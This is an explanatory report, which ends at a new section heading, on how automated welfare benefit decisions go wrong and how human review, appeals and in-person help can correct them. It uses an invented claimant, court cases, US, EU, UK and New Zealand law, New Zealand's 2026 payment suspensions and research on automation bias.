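# Human Review, Appeals and In-Person Help When Automated Welfare Decisions Are Wrong

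## How automated benefit decisions go wrong and how they can be corrected

Welfare agencies in many countries use software to register claims, check them against government databases, calculate payments, flag suspected fraud and send decision letters. A claimant (anyone who applies for or receives a benefit) may never deal with an official. An automated decision is one that software makes, or one that staff issue based on its output without examining the case themselves. An adverse decision refuses, reduces, suspends or ends a benefit, or demands repayment. Some adverse decisions are wrong, and the claimant then needs someone who can correct them.

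Agencies have practical reasons to automate. In *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), the US Department of Agriculture's Food and Nutrition Service encouraged states to adopt such tools because they could ease staff shortages and improve service in SNAP, the main US food-aid programme, which the states run and the department oversees. The budget law of July 2025 also leaves states with less to spend on caseworkers and more reason to worry about mistakes. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*, the law cuts the federal share of states' administrative costs from 50 to 25 percent from October 1, 2026, and requires states that make too many payment errors to pay part of the cost of the food benefits themselves.

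### One claim from application to payment

Dana Price is an invented claimant. She works part time in a warehouse, has a sixteen-year-old son and applies for SNAP on her phone. Her state is also invented, and it combines tools that the Food and Nutrition Service listed as running in different real states.

When an applicant sends her application at night, a bot (a program that repeats fixed clerical steps) can register it without staff if the agency already has her on file, as New Mexico's does. If she is new to the agency, an employee completes the registration. When she photographs her payslips, software like Kentucky's scans them into the system, and a worker attaches them to the right case.

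The program then compares what Dana typed with wage records, death records and the agency's existing records on her. Georgia's bot does something similar at recertification, the periodic check in which a recipient must prove eligibility again. It fills in the form and flags mismatches, but an employee must review the case and certify the household. In some programmes, software also gives each claim a risk score, an estimate of how likely the claim is to involve fraud or error.

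Dana then gets a human decision only if the employee reads her file. If the employee approves a queue of prepared files at a few seconds each, the decision is still automated, even if the letter has the employee's name on it.

In Texas, a bot compares death records with SNAP cases. When a death record perfectly matches the only member of a household, the bot automatically sends a notice of adverse action. If the recipient is alive, they have to respond to the notice.

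When it works correctly, automation can help keep benefits arriving. Illinois, Kentucky and New Mexico let software process periodic reports from households with no changes to declare, so those households don't have to wait for a clerk to confirm that nothing has changed.

### Five kinds of failure

Suppose a benefit's rules exclude a schoolchild's wages from household income, but the software counts them. Dana's son has a Saturday job, so the software puts her over the income limit. Her records and the arithmetic are correct, but the rule was coded wrongly, so the software makes the same mistake for every household with a working schoolchild. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued debts calculated by spreading annual income evenly over fortnights, is the best-known case of a faulty calculation applied to many people.

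A false or outdated data match usually affects one file at a time. Dana left a second job in March, but in June her old employer's return still lists her, so the program counts wages she no longer earns. Strict matching rules prevent only some of these errors. The perfect match that Texas requires should stop the bot from confusing two people with similar names, but it cannot help when the death record itself is wrong.

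Risk scores help investigators choose where to start when they cannot open every file, but agencies sometimes treat a high score as proof of wrongdoing. Suppose Dana moves three times in a year, her score rises, and the agency freezes her payments until she proves where she lives. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) traces six American systems through court papers, audits and press reports. One of them, Michigan's MiDAS, attributed fraud to roughly 40,000 unemployment claimants, and tens of thousands of the accusations were false. New York's labour department advertised more than $36 billion in "prevented fraud" but could not document the figure when state auditors asked.

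Dedyaev's six cases do not show how often scoring goes wrong, because the cases people contested are the best documented. They do show that the harm from a false alarm depends on how the score is used. In Michigan, false alarms harmed claimants, but Los Angeles County uses a predictive model to find people at risk of homelessness and offer them help, so a false alarm there means the county provides a service that somebody did not need.

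Dana could also lose her benefit without anyone finding her ineligible. The agency schedules a telephone interview during her shift, she misses it, and the system closes her application at the deadline. A refusal for an incomplete step like this is called a procedural denial, and it can happen even when the software works as intended. In Missouri, food-aid applicants were denied this way because they could not get through to the state's phone line. An agency that counts procedural denials as findings of ineligibility will overstate how many ineligible people it has turned away.

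Dana's father, who is seventy-eight and has no smartphone, never applies. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) describes how Colorado once required unemployment claimants to verify their identity with a smartphone, with no human alternative readily available. Smaller obstacles also stop people from applying. Scott (2026), in *The automated gatekeepers of CT's safety net*, an opinion piece about Connecticut, points out that digital access requires a working phone, a data plan, a common language, some skill and spare time. Gina Plata-Nino of the Food Research & Action Center, an anti-hunger group, told Nonprofit Quarterly that older adults and homeless people face the greatest digital barriers, and that most people on low incomes can get access only by phone. These are advocates' observations, not counts. People who give up on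 the first screen are hard to count because they may leave no case file. Their absence shows up, if at all, in take-up, the share of eligible people who receive a benefit.

### Where a person can step in

Human review means that an official with the information and authority to change the outcome examines the case. A clerk who can read a claimant's screen to her but cannot alter it is not providing human review. Human fallback is a working way to reach a person when the automated system fails or the claimant cannot use it. An agency with excellent reviewers still lacks a fallback if a claimant who is locked out of the website can reach them only through that website.

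An official can step in before the decision takes effect, which some laws require for certain decisions. After it, the claimant can ask for an internal review, a second look by the agency that made the decision; in the UK this is called mandatory reconsideration. Beyond the agency lies the independent appeal, a hearing before a tribunal, judge or hearing officer who can replace the agency's decision. And at any stage a community intermediary, meaning a person or organisation outside the deciding agency, can help the claimant apply, correct a record or appeal. What each of them can catch depends on the failure:

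| Failure | Official, before the decision takes effect | Internal review | Independent appeal | Helper beside the claimant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule coded wrongly | Only by checking the calculation against the rules | Seldom, if reviewers rely on the same code | Yes, for the person who appeals | May notice the same error in several cases |
| False or outdated match | Yes, by asking the claimant | Yes | Yes, but late | Can get the record corrected at its source |
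| Risk score | Yes, before payments stop | Yes, if the reviewer can see what raised the score | Only once there is a decision to appeal | Can gather proof |
| Procedural denial | Yes, by calling again or extending the deadline | Yes, if the agency will reopen the file | Depends on whether the tribunal may ask why the step was missed | Can get the step done in time |
| Never applied | No | No | No | Yes |

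These answers are based on what each person can see and has the power to change, and the results may be worse in practice. An official who checks a case before the letter goes out sees a file that software has already sorted and labelled, and may show automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Early checks also take up the staff time that the agency automated to save, and if the agency holds every claim for inspection, people whose claims were in order also have to wait.

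A miscoded rule is hard to correct through individual reviews and appeals. Dana's caseworker and the internal reviewer both see accurate records and correct arithmetic. A judge can check the legislation, find that her son's wages should not count and award her the money, but the program will still produce the wrong decision for other families in her position. Only the agency can fix the program. A high overturn rate (the share of decided reviews or appeals in which the original decision is changed) doesn't show how many families are affected, because it leaves out everyone who did not ask for a review.

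A right of appeal doesn't help Dana's father, because he has no decision to appeal. He needs a staffed counter, a paper form, or someone to help him apply. Norma Fernandez, who runs the digital-inclusion charity Everyone On, told Nonprofit Quarterly that her elderly mother cannot manage the online SNAP application alone, so she helps her with it every year. Many claimants have no relative who can do this. A volunteer can help them submit the application and attach the documents, but the agency can still refuse it.

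### When the correction comes

Say Dana receives $400 a month in food aid and has no savings. The agency stops her payments in June because of an old wage record. She asks for a review, wins in September and gets $1,200 in back payments. But in July she spent her rent money on food and had to pay a late fee, and in August she borrowed at interest. The back payments don't cover the fee or the interest, or make up for the meals she skipped. For a household with three months' expenses in the bank, the same mistake could have been only a nuisance. A correct decision within three days would help Dana far more than one after three months, but the agency's statistics would count either as one corrected decision.

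Dedyaev builds this into a four-point scale for appeal procedures. A score of zero means that there is no appeal or that it is a formality. At one, an appeal exists, but the claimant carries the burden and the cost. At two, the appeal works, and the agency suspends the sanction during the review. At three, the state also covers the cost of its error. The difference between one and two matters most to Dana, because at two she keeps getting her food money during the review. In Michigan, the lawsuits, new legislation and $20 million settlement took nine years.

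When an agency keeps paying people while they contest a decision, some of them will turn out to be ineligible, and the agency must then write the money off or demand it back from people who have already spent it. Continued payment also does not help first-time applicants, who have no payment to continue. They are protected only if the first decision is right or a wrong one is corrected quickly.

### Where "human fallback" comes from

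The best-known version of the fallback idea is the last of the five principles in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, "Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback". The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint in October 2022 after a year of public consultation. Under this principle, people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a human one "where appropriate", and to reach a person quickly when the system fails, makes an error or produces a result they want to contest. Where a system can withhold wages or impose immediate financial penalties, help should be available at once and, if possible, before the harm occurs.

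Two of the more detailed expectations are directly relevant to Dana's family. Agencies should test the fallback with people who have trouble with the software, because they are the most likely to need it. When an official overrules a decision, the agency should enter the new decision throughout the automated system, undo the consequences of the old one and take steps to prevent the same mistake from happening again. The Office conceded that a human fallback "will not always have the right answer", and noted that benefit programmes generally still kept their paper and phone routes.

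The Office called the Blueprint a non-binding white paper that created no enforceable right. In March 2024, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for the federal government, required federal agencies to provide "a fallback and escalation system" where practicable, along with a convenient way to opt out. The opt-out did not cover software used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud, so a claimant given a high risk score by such software could not have used it. In response to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, USDA (2024) and HHS, the health department, issued guidance covering appeals to human reviewers for benefits run by states and localities.

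President Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, according to the legal alert *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI* reports that the Blueprint disappeared from the White House website at the same time, and credits it with a strong influence on state and local rules. The text survives in the Biden White House archive. The Conference Board, a business research group, judged the Blueprint "likely no longer operative", but this changed little in law because the Blueprint had never been binding.

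In April 2025, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) replaced the 2024 memo but kept part of its substance. The new memo drops the word "fallback" and the general opt-out, but federal agencies must still give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put this and the other safeguards in place for high-impact uses, a category that is presumed to include decisions about benefits. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Labor Department reported full compliance, but the State Department's inventory had no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses, and HHS had not posted an updated inventory.

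The current memo would do little for Dana because it governs federal agencies, and a state agency decides her food aid. It also excludes software that only follows rules people have written, such as the bots that handled her application. The 2025 guidance from the USDA Food and Nutrition Service does apply to states. A state that wants to use AI in SNAP must first explain how it will audit the tool's individual actions to support an appeal. For the kinds of bot already on the Service's list, however, the state only has to notify the Service.

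## Arguments and laws on requiring a human decision-maker

### A hearing before the money stops

The oldest legal protection Dana could use comes from *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which predates the software. In that case, the US Supreme Court ruled that New York City could not end people's welfare payments without first offering them a hearing. One claimant, Juan DeJesus, had lost his aid for refusing treatment for drug addiction, though he said he did not use drugs. Another, Altagracia Guzman, was about to lose hers for refusing to help the city sue her estranged husband, and she argued that the policy did not cover her situation.

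The city already had checks before it stopped payments. A caseworker with doubts about a recipient's eligibility discussed them with her, a supervisor reviewed the file, and the recipient got seven days' notice and could write to a higher official. She could have a full hearing only after the payments had stopped. The majority thought this was too late for people who lived on the money, because someone with no income has to spend her days finding food and is badly placed to fight an agency. It required the city to give notice with reasons and to let recipients speak in person and question witnesses against them. A written objection was not enough, since many recipients could not write well enough to make their case. The decision-maker had to be someone who had played no part in the original decision, and had to give reasons based on the evidence at the hearing.

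People had made every decision the Court reviewed in *Goldberg*, so the case supports requiring an impartial person who listens, which is much more than requiring a human signature. An employee who spends a few seconds approving each prepared file would satisfy a rule that "a human must decide" but would meet none of the Court's requirements.

Reasons matter because a claimant can only answer what she knows about. If Dana's letter says only that her income is too high, she can do little except insist that it isn't. If it says that the agency counted $620 in June wages from her old warehouse job, she can reply that she left in March and send her final payslip. Idaho's Medicaid agency used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Its notices did not explain why a budget had fallen, and it at first withheld the formula as a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*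 (2016), a federal judge found that the formula produced arbitrary results and that the state had denied the recipients due process. A reviewer who had only the formula's output would have known as little about the reasons for a cut as the recipients did.

Some rules also cannot work without judgment. Under New Zealand's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act 2026*, the welfare ministry can give a beneficiary up to 20 more working days to answer its questions if she has "a good and sufficient reason" for being late. Somebody has to decide whether a hospital stay, a bereavement or a broken phone counts. But legislators can also remove judgment from a rule. The same Act says the ministry must suspend the benefit of someone who misses the deadline without an extension, and officials have no power to do otherwise, even if they think this is harsh.

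The last argument is that a human decision-maker can be held accountable, because a tribunal, a journalist or a member of parliament can ask an official why she stopped a payment. This only helps if the official could really have decided differently. Ben Green, who has studied policies on human oversight, argues that a nominal human check can shift blame onto staff and help justify the use of bad software.

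### The case against a reviewer for every decision

New Zealand's government has estimated how many staff it would need to do some automated welfare work by hand. Its Ministry of Social Development uses software to grant the Winter Energy Payment, a heating supplement, to more than 900,000 people without requiring them to apply. In the ministry's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025), officials estimated that granting the payment by hand would take about 600 full-time staff eight weeks, or roughly thirteen minutes per person. They also estimated that automating another task, counting child support payments as income, had saved the ministry from hiring about 150 people. Without new money, the ministry would have to move staff from other work, such as helping people find jobs, and applicants would wait longer.

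These estimates come from a ministry that wanted wider powers to automate, and the larger one also concerns software that approves payments. Hardly any pensioner would want an official to examine a heating payment before it arrived, and a rule that covered only adverse decisions would need far fewer staff. Still, staff time is limited, and a reviewer who spends an hour confirming a correct decision can't spend that hour helping someone whose case the software got wrong. South Africa's government went further, warning of "administrative paralysis" when it defended an online-only process.

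Justice Hugo Black argued in his *Goldberg* dissent that if an agency cannot stop paying someone without a long procedure, it will investigate more thoroughly before it starts paying. Current recipients' benefits would be more secure, but new applicants, who might be just as poor, would wait longer.

People are also inconsistent. Two officials can read the same medical report and disagree, and a claimant cannot choose which of them decides her case. Jerry Mashaw, an American scholar of administrative law, led a 1978 study of Social Security disability hearings that found that judges differed widely in how often they awarded benefits. A computer program applies the same rule to everyone, which is a form of fairness when the rule is right.

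Mashaw's more important objection is to relying on appeals at all. In *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974) and later in *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), he argued that hearings are a poor way to make a mass programme accurate. They cover only people who request them. People who have been paid too much have no reason to appeal, and many who have been paid too little don't know it, or are too ill or discouraged to appeal. When a claimant wins, the agency usually corrects her file without changing how it makes decisions.

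Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency makes 1,000 adverse decisions and 50 of them are wrong. If five of the 50 wronged claimants appeal and three win, the appeals correct three decisions. If the agency instead carefully checked 400 of the decisions at random, it would find about 20 mistakes. If half of these came from one miscoded rule, fixing the rule would prevent about 25 wrong decisions in the next 1,000, including decisions against people who would never have appealed. Mashaw concluded that agencies should manage accuracy across the whole system through sampling, supervision and training, and that courts should treat this as part of what due process requires.

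Sampling helps the other claimants already harmed by the rule only if the agency goes back and finds them. Its usefulness also depends on what the agency chooses to measure. American food aid already has the kind of quality control Mashaw wanted. Every month states sample their cases, and federal officials recheck some of them. From October 2027, the payment error rate will determine whether a state must pay part of the cost of benefits, but that rate covers only households receiving food aid. Wrongful denials and terminations go into a separate rate that carries no such penalty. A state manager under pressure to cut errors therefore has more reason to worry about overpaying Dana than about cutting her off by mistake. Someone who wrongly loses her benefit under such a system still needs a hearing.

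### Deciding when another check is worth it

Six years after *Goldberg*, the Supreme Court declined to extend it to disability benefits. George Eldridge was receiving these benefits when the Social Security Administration sent him a questionnaire and gathered reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. The agency then told him that it had tentatively found his disability had ended. He disputed this in writing, but the agency stopped his payments. He could have had a full hearing afterward, but he argued that he was entitled to one before the payments stopped.

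In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court ruled against him and set out the test that American courts still use. They weigh three things:

- the claimant's interest, meaning what she stands to lose and for how long;
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much an additional safeguard would probably reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguard would take.

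The majority thought that disability benefits, unlike the welfare payments in *Goldberg*, did not depend on financial need, so a recipient might have other income. It also thought that doctors' reports were better suited to a decision on paper than disputes about someone's honesty. Justice William Brennan replied in dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed.

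Like the claimants in *Goldberg*, Dana lives on the payments, but her dispute is over a wage record, which a payslip can settle without a hearing. The test might therefore favour a cheaper safeguard, such as a phone call before the payments stop.

The second factor can be put in numbers. Suppose that 5 percent of a program's adverse decisions are wrong, that each wrong one costs the claimant $1,500, and that an official who reviews them before they take effect catches 40 percent of the mistakes. Among 1,000 decisions 50 are wrong, the official catches 20, and claimants keep $30,000 that they would have lost. Per review, that is

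0.05 × 0.40 × $1,500 = $30.

If an official's time costs $45 an hour, a review pays for itself as long as it takes less than 40 minutes.

Averages like this don't show where the mistakes are. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 decisions rest on old wage records and 40 of those are wrong, while the other 800 contain only 10 mistakes. Reviewing a wage-record case then prevents $120 of loss on average, and reviewing one of the others prevents $7.50. An agency that can afford only 200 reviews could prevent four-fifths of the loss that reviewing all 1,000 would prevent, if it reviewed the wage-record cases. To identify those cases as the ones to review, it needs the kind of sampling that Mashaw recommended.

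The calculation also assumes that the official never overturns a correct decision. If she overturns 1 percent of the 950 correct decisions, nine or ten ineligible households keep payments of about $1,500 each, which costs $14.25 per review and cuts the net gain to $15.75. At a little over 2 percent, the net gain falls to zero. A review is still worthwhile at a higher rate if one cares less about a dollar paid to someone slightly over the income limit than about a dollar taken from someone who needs it for food, as one might reasonably do. But if officials also check approvals, they will wrongly overturn some of those too, and that harms the people the review was supposed to protect.

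Several other things are missing:

- A wrongful loss of $1,500 can lead to an eviction that costs far more. On the other hand, a claimant who would have won on appeal and got her $1,500 back loses the use of the money for a while, so catching the mistake early is worth less to her than the full amount.
- Reviews delay correct decisions as well as wrong ones.
- The 40 percent is an assumption, and experiments give reason to doubt that reviewers do so well in every setting. If all 50 mistakes come from one miscoded rule and the official uses the same code, she may catch none.

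Danielle Citron, a law professor, also argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that an agency pays only once to correct a program, while the correction protects every later claimant. Comparing that expense with one claimant's loss can make the correction seem too expensive when it may be well worth the money.

In an article on *Mathews* published the same year, Mashaw objected to the test itself, arguing that the Court had reduced due process to a calculation of costs and benefits and ignored the value people place on having a say in decisions about their own lives. He also doubted that judges could get the figures the test required. The parties in *Mathews* could not agree on how often the agency was wrong. The reversal rate was 58.6 percent for claimants who reached a hearing, but 3.3 percent for all terminations, including those that nobody appealed. Neither number is the error rate,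 since appellants are a self-selected group and some people who did not appeal would have won.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's main rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its 2018 privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision made solely by automated means. The same article allows an automated decision if a national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards, so a human decision-maker is not always required. This exception is important for welfare agencies because they act under national laws. Germany's social code, for instance, lets an authority issue a benefit decision entirely by machine unless there is cause for an official to handle the case, but the authority must consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would have missed.

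Article 22 of the GDPR explicitly gives people a right to human intervention when an automated decision is based on a contract or on consent. For decisions authorised by law, it requires only "suitable measures", which the regulation's preamble says should include human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. The usual result is a human review on request.

An agency cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having an employee copy out a score. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), about a German credit-rating company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that a caseworker almost always follows. How independent the caseworker has to be is less clear, and a regulator would have to look at what staff actually do.

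The EU's AI Act classes as high-risk any AI system that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them (Annex III, point 5(a)). Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that a person can understand the output, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much (automation bias), and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the training, authority and support to do it, and to tell claimants that it uses the system. Under Article 86, a person who receives an adverse decision can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role in it.

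None of these articles requires an official to examine each case. Article 14 requires two people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it, but it has no similar rule for benefits. The Act's definition of AI also excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, which leaves out many benefit calculators, however harmful their mistakes.

Most of this is not yet in force. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but after a political agreement in May the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems. Public authorities already using such a system have until August 2, 2030 to comply, or less time if its design changes significantly. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions defining those systems were postponed. A claimant who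 invoked it today would therefore probably face an argument about whether it applies yet.

In the UK, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for running it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with looser rules, in force from February 5, 2026. An organisation may now make most significant decisions automatically if it tells the person about the decision, lets her make representations, has a human intervene if she asks, and lets her contest the outcome. The limits are tighter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as the health records involved in most disability claims. An agency can still automate these decisions if the law authorises them and there is a substantial public interest. A decision counts as automated when it has no "meaningful human involvement",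 and ministers can make regulations on what that phrase covers.

For US federal agencies, the relevant rule is OMB memo M-25-21, issued in April 2025. It provides for timely human review "when appropriate" for people already affected by a decision. Before a decision, it requires human oversight that is "suitable" for high-impact uses, and a fail-safe where practicable. It doesn't require an official to approve each case, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the safeguards for a particular use by giving written reasons.

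Dana's protection comes from older rules, namely *Goldberg* and the federal regulations on food aid. Under them, her state must normally give her at least ten days' notice before it cuts or ends her benefit, and must keep paying at the old rate if she asks for a hearing within that time. It has 60 days from her request to hold the hearing and decide. The continued payments end when her certification period does, so they will not help her if the agency closes her case at recertification. SNAP law also requires state employees hired on merit to certify households, a rare example of a rule that requires human involvement before a decision is made.

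New Zealand's new law goes furthest towards automation. Parliament passed it under urgency in late May 2026, without public submissions, and most of it came into force on July 1. The explanatory note to the *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* defines an automated decision as one with "no substantial human involvement". Before the law changed, the Ministry of Social Development could use automated decisions only for listed purposes. It can now approve software to make any decision under the welfare laws it administers. Louise Upston, the minister responsible, argued in the National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) that the change would deliver support efficiently and consistently, and said it did not alter who was eligible. The software follows fixed rules, and the ministry has said it will not use generative AI like ChatGPT, according to 1News' *Govt lauds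 new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026).

The Act requires the ministry to have a standard for automated decisions that covers human oversight, along with accuracy, bias, transparency and other topics. The ministry decides what the standard says about oversight. It must first consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission, but it does not need their consent. Claimants keep their rights to a review by a committee and then to an independent appeal. Work and Income, the ministry's benefits service, promises in *Modernising our processes* (2026) to tell people when it has used automation and to have a person carry out every review they ask for.

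The ministry's disclosure statement on New Zealand's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) explains when staff are involved in the yearly check on whether a beneficiary still qualifies. If she confirms online that nothing has changed, software renews the benefit. If she reports a change, a member of staff works out what she is owed. If she does not answer in time, software suspends the benefit, and the ministry cancels it after eight weeks without a response (some pensioners living abroad or on special rates have two years). An official must also consider whether to ask for more information before payments continue if someone has reported no change for three years, or receives only certain supplementary payments and declares no income. The ministry says this helps ensure that entitlements are accurate. New Zealand therefore requires human review before some decisions to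 continue payments, but not before software suspends them.

A *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* in the New Zealand Gazette (2026) gives an example of this involving two benefits paid to people raising someone else's child. Since July 1, software has been able to suspend either benefit when the carer misses the deadline.

CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) objects that the ministry decides which cases are simple enough for software and can rewrite its own standard without going to Parliament. The charity wants disability payments kept free of automation until the Law Commission has finished a review of automated government decisions. It also argues that a system designed to save money will tend to refuse people. The ministry expected the 2025 and 2026 laws together to save NZ$158 million over five years, but attributed only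 about NZ$20.5 million to the 2026 law, all of it from a stricter process when a beneficiary's child turns 18. The charity's worry about the standard has support inside government, where the Privacy Commissioner's office welcomed the added safeguards but remained concerned about the breadth of the power.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Human review before the decision | Human review on request | Explanation |
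|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | In force | Yes by default, but national law can authorise automated decisions | Usually, as a safeguard in that national law | Yes, under related articles |
| EU AI Act | High-risk rules apply from December 2, 2027 | No; trained staff must oversee the system | No | Yes, under Article 86 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | In force since February 5, 2026 | No | Yes | Must tell people about the decision |
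| US memo M-25-21 | In force, for federal agencies only | No; "suitable" oversight | Yes, "when appropriate" | No general right for the claimant |
| US food-aid rules | In force | Yes, to certify a household | Yes, with payments continuing if the claimant asks in time | Yes, in the notice |
| New Zealand's 2026 Act | Mostly in force since July 1, 2026 | Only before continuing some payments | Yes | The ministry promises to say when it used automation |

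### New Zealand's wrongly suspended payments

Six weeks after the new Act took effect, New Zealand's ministry apologised for stopping payments to people who were entitled to them. The suspensions happened under the earlier law, although the timing made them look like the failure that critics had predicted. The *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Bill* (2025) had introduced yearly checks, partly handled by software, and the ministry began sending them out in March 2026. About 330,000 people a year now have to confirm their circumstances, and their payments stop if they don't reply in time.

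The Ministry of Social Development's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026), published on September 10, describes two problems. The first affected 16,270 people on New Zealand Superannuation, the state pension, or the Veteran's Pension. Some pensioners have to complete the yearly check because of another payment they receive, and when they missed the deadline they lost their Winter Energy Payment as well. This was unintended and happened because the ministry had left a clause protecting the energy payment out of the legislation. The most any one person was owed was NZ$301.06.

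Neither the software nor the staff had misapplied the law. An official who checked each of these suspensions against the statute would have found it correct, just as Dana's caseworker finds nothing wrong when a rule has been miscoded. Noticing the pattern could have helped, and it seems that staff did notice it. News Wire's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026), an article written by AI from the ministry's full report, says that an employee asked on April 30 why pensioners were losing the payment. According to the article, staff and clients kept asking for three months and were told that the system was working as the law required. Senior leaders did not learn the full extent until August 13. If this is right, the ministry had some human oversight, but front-line staff had no way to get their doubts to anyone who could change the rule.

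The second problem, which bears on human review, was a backlog of replies that led to another 14,450 suspensions. Of these, 2,460 affected people on a main benefit, who were owed NZ$390 on average, and 11,990 affected people receiving supplementary help, such as money for rent, who were owed NZ$140 on average. The ministry had done about 137,000 checks by then, or roughly ten for every such suspension. Some suspensions were resolved before the next payday and cost the person nothing. Chief executive Debbie Power said some people "did all the right things but still had their payments suspended".

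The ministry had expected about a third of those who replied to report a change in their circumstances, but around 80 percent did. Staff have to handle each change, so every 1,000 replies brought them about 800 cases instead of some 330. Fewer clients than expected used the online form, which added to the work. A fault in the ministry's email alerts also left some people unaware that they had a letter waiting.

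Staff processing was the immediate cause of the errors in these cases, and a bad forecast of the workload lay behind it. As far as the ministry's findings show, the software did not wrongly judge anyone ineligible. The Public Service Association, the union for the ministry's workers, blames the loss of more than 700 jobs at the ministry, almost a tenth of its workforce, in *MSD errors just the beginning as the impact of cuts is felt* (2026). The two explanations are compatible, since a larger staff could have coped with a worse forecast. Even the union's warning about automation, *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), describes what went wrong as a "rushed law change processed by real people".

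Automation still played a part. The backlog of unread forms cost claimants money only because the deadline stopped their payments whether or not anyone had opened the forms. According to the ministry's disclosure statement, software suspends people who have not replied. It probably did so here too, though the findings do not show who or what triggered each suspension. If the ministry had paused the deadline as soon as a reply arrived, most of these people would have been paid while they waited. This would have required no extra reviewers, but the ministry would have overpaid some people whose circumstances had changed.

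The 2026 Act keeps the same division of work and extends the yearly checks to more benefits. People who report a change still wait for a member of staff, and those recorded as not replying have their benefits suspended at the deadline. The ministry expects the queue to shorten as its records become more up to date, says it has put more resources into the work, and has promised to carry out its review's recommendations. Requiring a person to approve every suspension could make things worse if the same staff had to do it, because they would have less time to open replies.

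The episode also showed how hard it is to hold anyone to account for errors that nobody is counting. According to News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026), also written by AI, Prime Minister Christopher Luxon told Parliament in August that he was confident the checks had not led to wrongful cancellations of main benefits. A week later, Upston said no when asked whether any had been wrongly cut, then "Possibly" when pressed about the delays. The ministry could not have given them a figure, because it had no central record of which suspensions were its own fault. To produce a figure, its staff went through 51,000 client files individually.

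## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch automated errors

To catch the mistake in Dana's file before the agency stopped her payments, an official would have to notice that the wages in it were out of date. The earlier cost calculation used an assumed catch rate of 40 percent for such mistakes. Many laws that require a human check are also based on the assumption that people can do it well, which lawmakers have seldom tested.

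### What oversight policies ask of people

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan sorted 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts by the kind of human oversight they call for. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. An agency can get around the wording of such a rule by having an employee approve the output. Another fourteen stress that staff must be free to overrule the software. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer should be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information.

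Green then asked whether people do these things in practice, and concluded from the vast majority of the research that they can't do them reliably. Police in London judged matches from a live facial-recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges overruled risk-assessment tools, but often to detain defendants whom the tools had recommended for release. In some experiments, explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong. Training reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it.

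Catching automated errors is difficult partly because it is harder than making the prediction oneself. An agency usually adopts predictive software because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes.

Green's warning about shifting blame onto staff draws on a case in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man based on a facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed the investigation rather than the technology. By his own account, the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and he was one of the people responsible for using it.

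Green instead proposes examining the software and the staff together before the agency starts using the software. The agency would have to explain in writing why the software suits the decision and show by experiment that its staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology. Green would let software make most decisions that need little discretion if it has proved trustworthy, and he warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. He would leave a decision entirely to people if it needs a lot of discretion and the software is unreliable.

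Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that nobody can look up the answer to, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. An official who has Dana's final payslip can see that the wage record is wrong. Green's pessimism therefore applies more directly to fraud scores than to data matches that an official can check against a document like the payslip.

### Deferring to a computer, or to one's own opinion

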